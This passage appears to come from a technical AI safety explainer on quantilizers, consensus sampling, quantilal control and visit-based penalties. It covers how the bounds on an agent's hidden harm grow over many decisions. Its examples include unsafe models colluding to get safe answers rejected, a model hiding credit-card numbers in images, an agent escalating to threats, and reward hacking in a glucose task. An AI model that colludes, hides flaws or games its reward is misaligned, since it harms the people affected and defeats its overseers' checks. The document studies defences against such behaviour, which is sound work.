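R × (average chance of an unsafe answer under the s safest models).

The same proof covers expected hidden cost, so R corresponds to 1/q in the bound k/q, and R = 20 allows the same increase in harm as q = 0.05. Kalai and colleagues also show that the unsafe models have no more influence than someone who receives R samples from the safe models and may return one of them or nothing. This is best-of-n with an adversary ranking the samples, which is why the multiplier is the same.

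Allowing more risk lets a quantilizer achieve a higher score. Consensus sampling uses no score, and allowing more risk makes it abstain less often. The designer of a quantilizer also needs a known distribution with a limit on its harm. For consensus sampling, the designer needs enough of the models to be safe but does not have to know which ones are.

A quantilizer could use consensus sampling to supply its base distribution. Let Z be the chance that a round produces an accepted answer. If the method repeats rounds until it accepts an answer, the base cost is at most the average base cost of the s safest models divided by Z. For the school roof, suppose two imitators match the human γ exactly and a third proposes a bizarre plan 90% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 that used an equal mixture of the three as its base distribution would always take a bizarre plan, since such plans would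 make up 30% of that distribution. With consensus sampling and s = 2, Z is at least 1/2, so the base cost is at most 0.2. The same quantilizer then has an expected hidden cost of at most 4, only twice the original bound.

This depends on the two good imitators agreeing. Kalai and colleagues measure agreement by *overlap*, which is 1 when two models give every answer the same probability and 0 when they have no answers in common. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of returning nothing after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. It takes 29 rounds to bring that limit below 5%, and the risk may then be 29 times that of the safe models. The overlap between ordinary language models can be far smaller for long texts, because there are many ways to word the same plan. The method is much better suited to short answers, such as a choice from a fixed list of plans.

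Agreement among models also doesn't protect against a mistake they share. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against a hidden flaw planted in one model than against prompts that make most models misbehave. Imitators trained on similar records may well be ignorant about the same new situation, and they would then all assign some probability to the acts that worry Cohen and colleagues.

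Kalai and colleagues tried consensus sampling on 30 image prompts. Two of the three sources were ordinary samples from the same image model, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never returned one. The share of prompts for which it returned nothing fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy because the two safe sources overlapped completely and the third gave its own picture a probability of 1, which made it easy to catch.

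*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling too often returns no answer, and that unsafe models can work together to get safe answers rejected by giving them very low probabilities. It proposes a version that always answers. If every round fails, this version returns one of the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance. The paper reports better safety and usefulness in its experiments, and proves that the risk is at most the number of models times the average risk of the safe ones, plus a term it treats as negligible.

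That term is the chance that every round fails, (1 − Z)^R, multiplied by the chance that the fallback answer is unsafe, so it is small only if the models agree fairly often. With ten models, the proof allows at most ten rounds. If Z is 0.01, all ten fail about 90% of the time, and the agent then acts on a fallback answer that its models could not agree on. A fundraising agent with access to the parents' bank accounts would be safer if it returned nothing and asked a person.

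## What happens to the guarantee over many decisions

The k/q limit on a quantilizer's expected hidden cost applies to a single decision. An agent that raises money for a school roof may make hundreds of decisions, such as whom to write to and what to say. Its designer has to choose whether it quantilizes each decision separately or the whole plan at once. MIRI lists repeated games, in which an agent faces one decision after another, among the situations that ordinary quantilizers handle poorly.

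### Two numbers between 0 and 1

Taylor illustrates the difference with a small game. An agent names two numbers between 0 and 1, and its score is their sum. The base distribution makes all pairs equally likely, and q is 0.125.

If the agent quantilizes the pair, it draws from the top 12.5% of all pairs. These are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which fill a triangle in one corner of the unit square. If it quantilizes each number separately, it draws both numbers from the top 12.5% of the interval, between 0.875 and 1, so the pair comes from a square that covers 1/64 of the unit square.

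Suppose that only the pairs in the small square do harm, all equally. A draw from the base distribution lands there one time in 64. Quantilizing each number separately lands there every time, so the expected hidden harm is 64 times that of the base distribution. Quantilizing the pair as a whole lands there one time in eight, so the expected hidden harm is 8 times that of the base distribution.

The separate method also has a higher average score, 1.875 compared with 1.667, because it selects more strictly. A designer who accepts a factor of 64 could average slightly more, 1.882, by quantilizing the pair with q = 1/64. If she wanted a factor of 8 but had to treat the numbers separately, she could use q = 0.354 for each and average 1.646. So in this game separate quantilizing is nearly as good as quantilizing the pair, provided she knows which factor she is accepting.

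### How the factor grows

The probability of a sequence of acts is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. A quantilizer can multiply each of these by up to 1/q. Over T separate decisions, the probability of any sequence is therefore at most

(1/q)^T × its probability under the base distribution.

With q = 0.1, ten quantilized decisions can make harm up to 10^10 times as likely as it would be if people made them. Harm that people would do once in ten billion projects could become certain. This happens if the harm takes ten steps, people take each step a tenth of the time, and each step ranks above the other options in its decision.

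To keep the factor for the whole sequence at 20, the designer could use a larger q for each decision. This q would have to be at least 0.74 for ten decisions and at least 0.997 for 1,000, which would make the agent almost an imitator.

A version of the same problem arises in language models. Instead of sampling n complete answers, a system can sample n versions of the next few words (a block), keep the best one and continue from there. Beirami and colleagues prove that the limit on KL divergence then grows in proportion to the number of blocks. For best-of-20, it is 2.05 for a complete answer but 20.5 for an answer in ten blocks. The system samples only 200 blocks, yet it in effect selects among 20^10 (about ten trillion) complete answers. Strict selection therefore takes little computation and is easy to overlook. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total KL divergence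 of a model's output instead of the divergence per word.

### When costs add up

The factor stays at 1/q, however many decisions the agent makes, if the hidden cost of the sequence is the sum of the costs of the separate decisions and no decision changes the situation in which the agent makes later ones. The cost of each decision is then at most 1/q times its base cost, so the total cost is at most 1/q times the total base cost.

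Suppose the fundraising agent works for 500 schools in turn, with q = 0.05. On average it picks one bizarre plan, so the expected hidden harm is 1,000 units. People running the same 500 projects would cause 50 units of expected harm. The agent's expected harm is 20 times theirs, the same ratio as for one roof.

The second condition matters as much as the first. An agent might write to parents every day to raise money, making each letter either a little pushier or a little gentler than the last. People do each half the time. After ten pushier letters in a row, the next step is an open threat, and only the threat does harm. People get that far in one campaign out of 1,024. If pushier letters raise more money, an agent that quantilizes each day's choice with q = 0.5 always picks the pushier letter, so it gets that far in every campaign. The harm still adds up day by day, since it all happens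 on one day, but the expected harm is 1,024 times what people would cause instead of twice as much.

Taylor's share-trading case violates the first condition. Every minute, an AI buys or sells one share of Google, and the base distribution makes both equally likely. Another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. If the AI chooses the right sequence of purchases and sales, that program is the source code of a hostile AI.

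Every one of these trades is ordinary, and the AI makes none of them more than twice as likely as a trader who tosses a coin would. If the harms of separate trades simply added up, the AI would be at most twice as harmful as that trader. But the coin would produce the whole record with a probability of only 2^(−1,000,000). An agent that quantilized the whole sequence with q = 0.1 could raise this probability at most tenfold.

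Taylor does not think that separate quantilizing would produce the hostile program, because an agent that ranks each trade by its profit has no reason to favour the minutes that spell it out. But under the assumption, the hostile trader would still count as safe, along with the harmless one. The risk is more serious if the agent scores trades by their long-run effects and can foresee that the program would send it money. Taylor suspects that quantilizing decisions separately is usually safe, but leaves open which assumption about costs would allow it and still rule out the hostile trader.

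### Whole plans or single steps

A designer who doesn't want to assume that the total harm is the sum of the harms from each act can have the agent sample whole plans. The cap of 1/q then applies to every pattern of acts, including those nobody has thought of.

Choosing among whole plans requires a base distribution over them. Recordings of complete projects could supply one, but they are scarce. A model that predicts people's actions one step at a time also gives a probability for each plan, but its errors multiply. If it overestimates the probability of every step of a harmful 100-step plan by 10%, it overestimates the probability of the plan almost 14,000-fold. The agent must also be able to score each plan before starting, including how the plan would respond to events along the way.

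Even with a good base distribution, a moderate q achieves little when the agent quantilizes a long plan as a whole. Suppose the agent in Taylor's game names 100 numbers instead of two. With q = 0.05, quantilizing each number separately gives an average of 0.975, but quantilizing the whole list gives only about 0.56, barely above the base distribution's 0.5, because the high and low numbers in a random list mostly cancel out. To reach 0.975 with the whole list, the agent would need a q of about 10^(−118), and it could never find such a list by sampling.

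For a very small q, the agent would have to search for good plans, and nobody has a general search method that respects the cap. One suggestion is to train the agent against an opponent that looks for a hidden cost that is low under the base distribution but high for the agent. Similar methods already exist for training imitators. However, this protects only against costs that the opponent can learn to recognize, and an opponent that examined one trade at a time would miss the hostile program.

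The alternative is to sample each step separately and assume that costs add up across steps. This is far easier to compute and selects much more strictly, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

### Kosoy's quantilal control

Kosoy developed a method for cases where costs add up but earlier decisions affect later ones, as with the letters to parents. It applies to a finite *Markov decision process*, a model with finitely many states and actions in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent receives a reward in each state, and later rewards may count for less. A reference policy, such as what people would do in each state, replaces the base distribution.

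Kosoy assumes that hidden penalties have the same form as rewards. Each state has an unknown, nonnegative penalty, and penalties add up over time with the same discount as rewards. The designer knows only that the average penalty under the reference policy is at most k. A *quantilal* policy guarantees the highest value when an adversary sets the penalties within this limit.

Let Z(s) be the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, with later times discounted if later rewards are, and let Z₀(s) be the same share under the reference policy. The guaranteed value is still the average reward minus t × k, as it is for a single decision, but t is now the largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s). It therefore measures how much more often the agent reaches a state, rather than how much more often it takes an act. In the letter-writing example, an agent with t = 20 could make a threat in at most 20 campaigns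 out of 1,024, or about 2%, though it could still write a pushier letter on any particular day.

Kosoy proves that there is always a quantilal policy that depends only on the current state and the time. If each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, there is one that depends only on the state. The same is true of ordinary optimal policies, but a quantilal policy may have to randomize. It also has no simple description like "draw from the top 5%", because an agent has to pass through some states to reach others and so cannot freely choose how to divide its time among them.

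With the same fixed discounting, a computer can find a quantilal policy in *polynomial time*, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The guaranteed value is found by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. Quantilizing is therefore not fundamentally harder than maximizing in this setting, as long as the designer knows how actions lead to states.

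The share-trading case is still a problem. If the state records only the latest trade, no penalty on states can represent the harm from the whole pattern. Including the full record in the state makes the assumption hold, but it creates more than 2^1,000,000 states, so even a method that runs in time polynomial in the number of states is too slow to use.

### Limiting which states an agent reaches

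Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested a similar idea on larger tasks. In one, an agent gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and its score puts too much weight on saving money. One policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, so its individual actions looked normal, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

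They compared two penalties based on the chi-squared divergence. One applied to the agent's choice of action in each state, and the other to how often it visited each combination of state and action. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best weight they found for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits |
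|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

The penalty on visits did better than the penalty on actions in all four tasks. The difference was small in traffic control, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks the penalty on actions brought no improvement over the base policy. A designer who cannot measure true reward would not know the best weight, but the penalty on visits also worked over a wider range of weights.

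Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a minimum true reward. A penalty on visits can guarantee one if the score and the true reward have a known correlation r under the base policy. The true reward is sure to improve if the score rises by more than √((1 − r²) × D) standard deviations, where D is the chi-squared divergence in visits. With r = 0.8 and D = 1, a rise of more than 0.6 standard deviations is enough.

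Visits are harder to measure than actions. Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a second network to distinguish the agent's visits from the base policy's, so their agents only approximated the penalty in the theorem. Penalties on visits and on actions are equivalent for a language model that writes a single answer, because the whole answer counts as one act, but they differ once a model holds a long conversation or uses tools.

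A penalty on visits may also fail to single out the policy the designer wants. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this in four small gridworlds. It compared a safe starting policy, a policy trained on the true reward, and a policy that exploited errors in the observed reward. In many cases, the policy trained on the true reward did not rank first at any penalty weight.

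For example, suppose the safe policy has an observed reward of 0 and a divergence of 0, the desired policy has 2 and 4, and the exploiting policy has 5 and 6. The desired policy beats the safe one only if the weight on divergence is below 0.5, and beats the exploiting one only if the weight is above 1.5, so no weight selects it. A cautious designer would choose a large weight and keep the safe policy, which does no harm but gains nothing.

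### Repeated uniform draws

An agent that draws uniformly from an acceptable set also becomes more likely to do harm as it makes more decisions. If a share m/|S| of the acceptable acts is harmful each time, and the draws are independent, the probability of at least one harmful act in T decisions is

1 − (1 − m/|S|)^T.

If 1% of the acceptable acts are harmful, this reaches 63% after 100 decisions.

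However, separate uniform draws do not favour any pattern. If the acceptable sets stay the same, every sequence of acceptable acts is equally likely, so the chance of a harmful pattern is the share of those sequences that are harmful. An agent that accepted both buying and selling would trade like the coin-tosser and almost certainly never write the hostile program. But the harmful share may be large if most acts that pass the test are bizarre.
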